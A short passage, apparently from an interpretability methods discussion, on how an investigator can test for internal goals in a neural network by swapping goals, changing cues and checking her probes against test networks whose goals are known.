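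If the effect of swapping in a different goal fades, the network may be computing its goal on demand, or it may be copying a stored goal from its weights at every step. To help tell these apart, the investigator can try changing the cue. If no cue she tries changes the goal, it is more likely to be a fixed one that the network keeps refreshing, though she may not have found the right cue.

The hardest case is a network that adapts well to changed tasks even though probes find no goal in it and none of the swaps tried changes its behaviour. Its adaptability is good evidence of a goal, but the investigator may have changed too few components, recorded at the wrong moment or used the wrong kind of probe. She can rule these out only to the extent that her methods have worked on test networks whose known goals are spread out or computed on demand.
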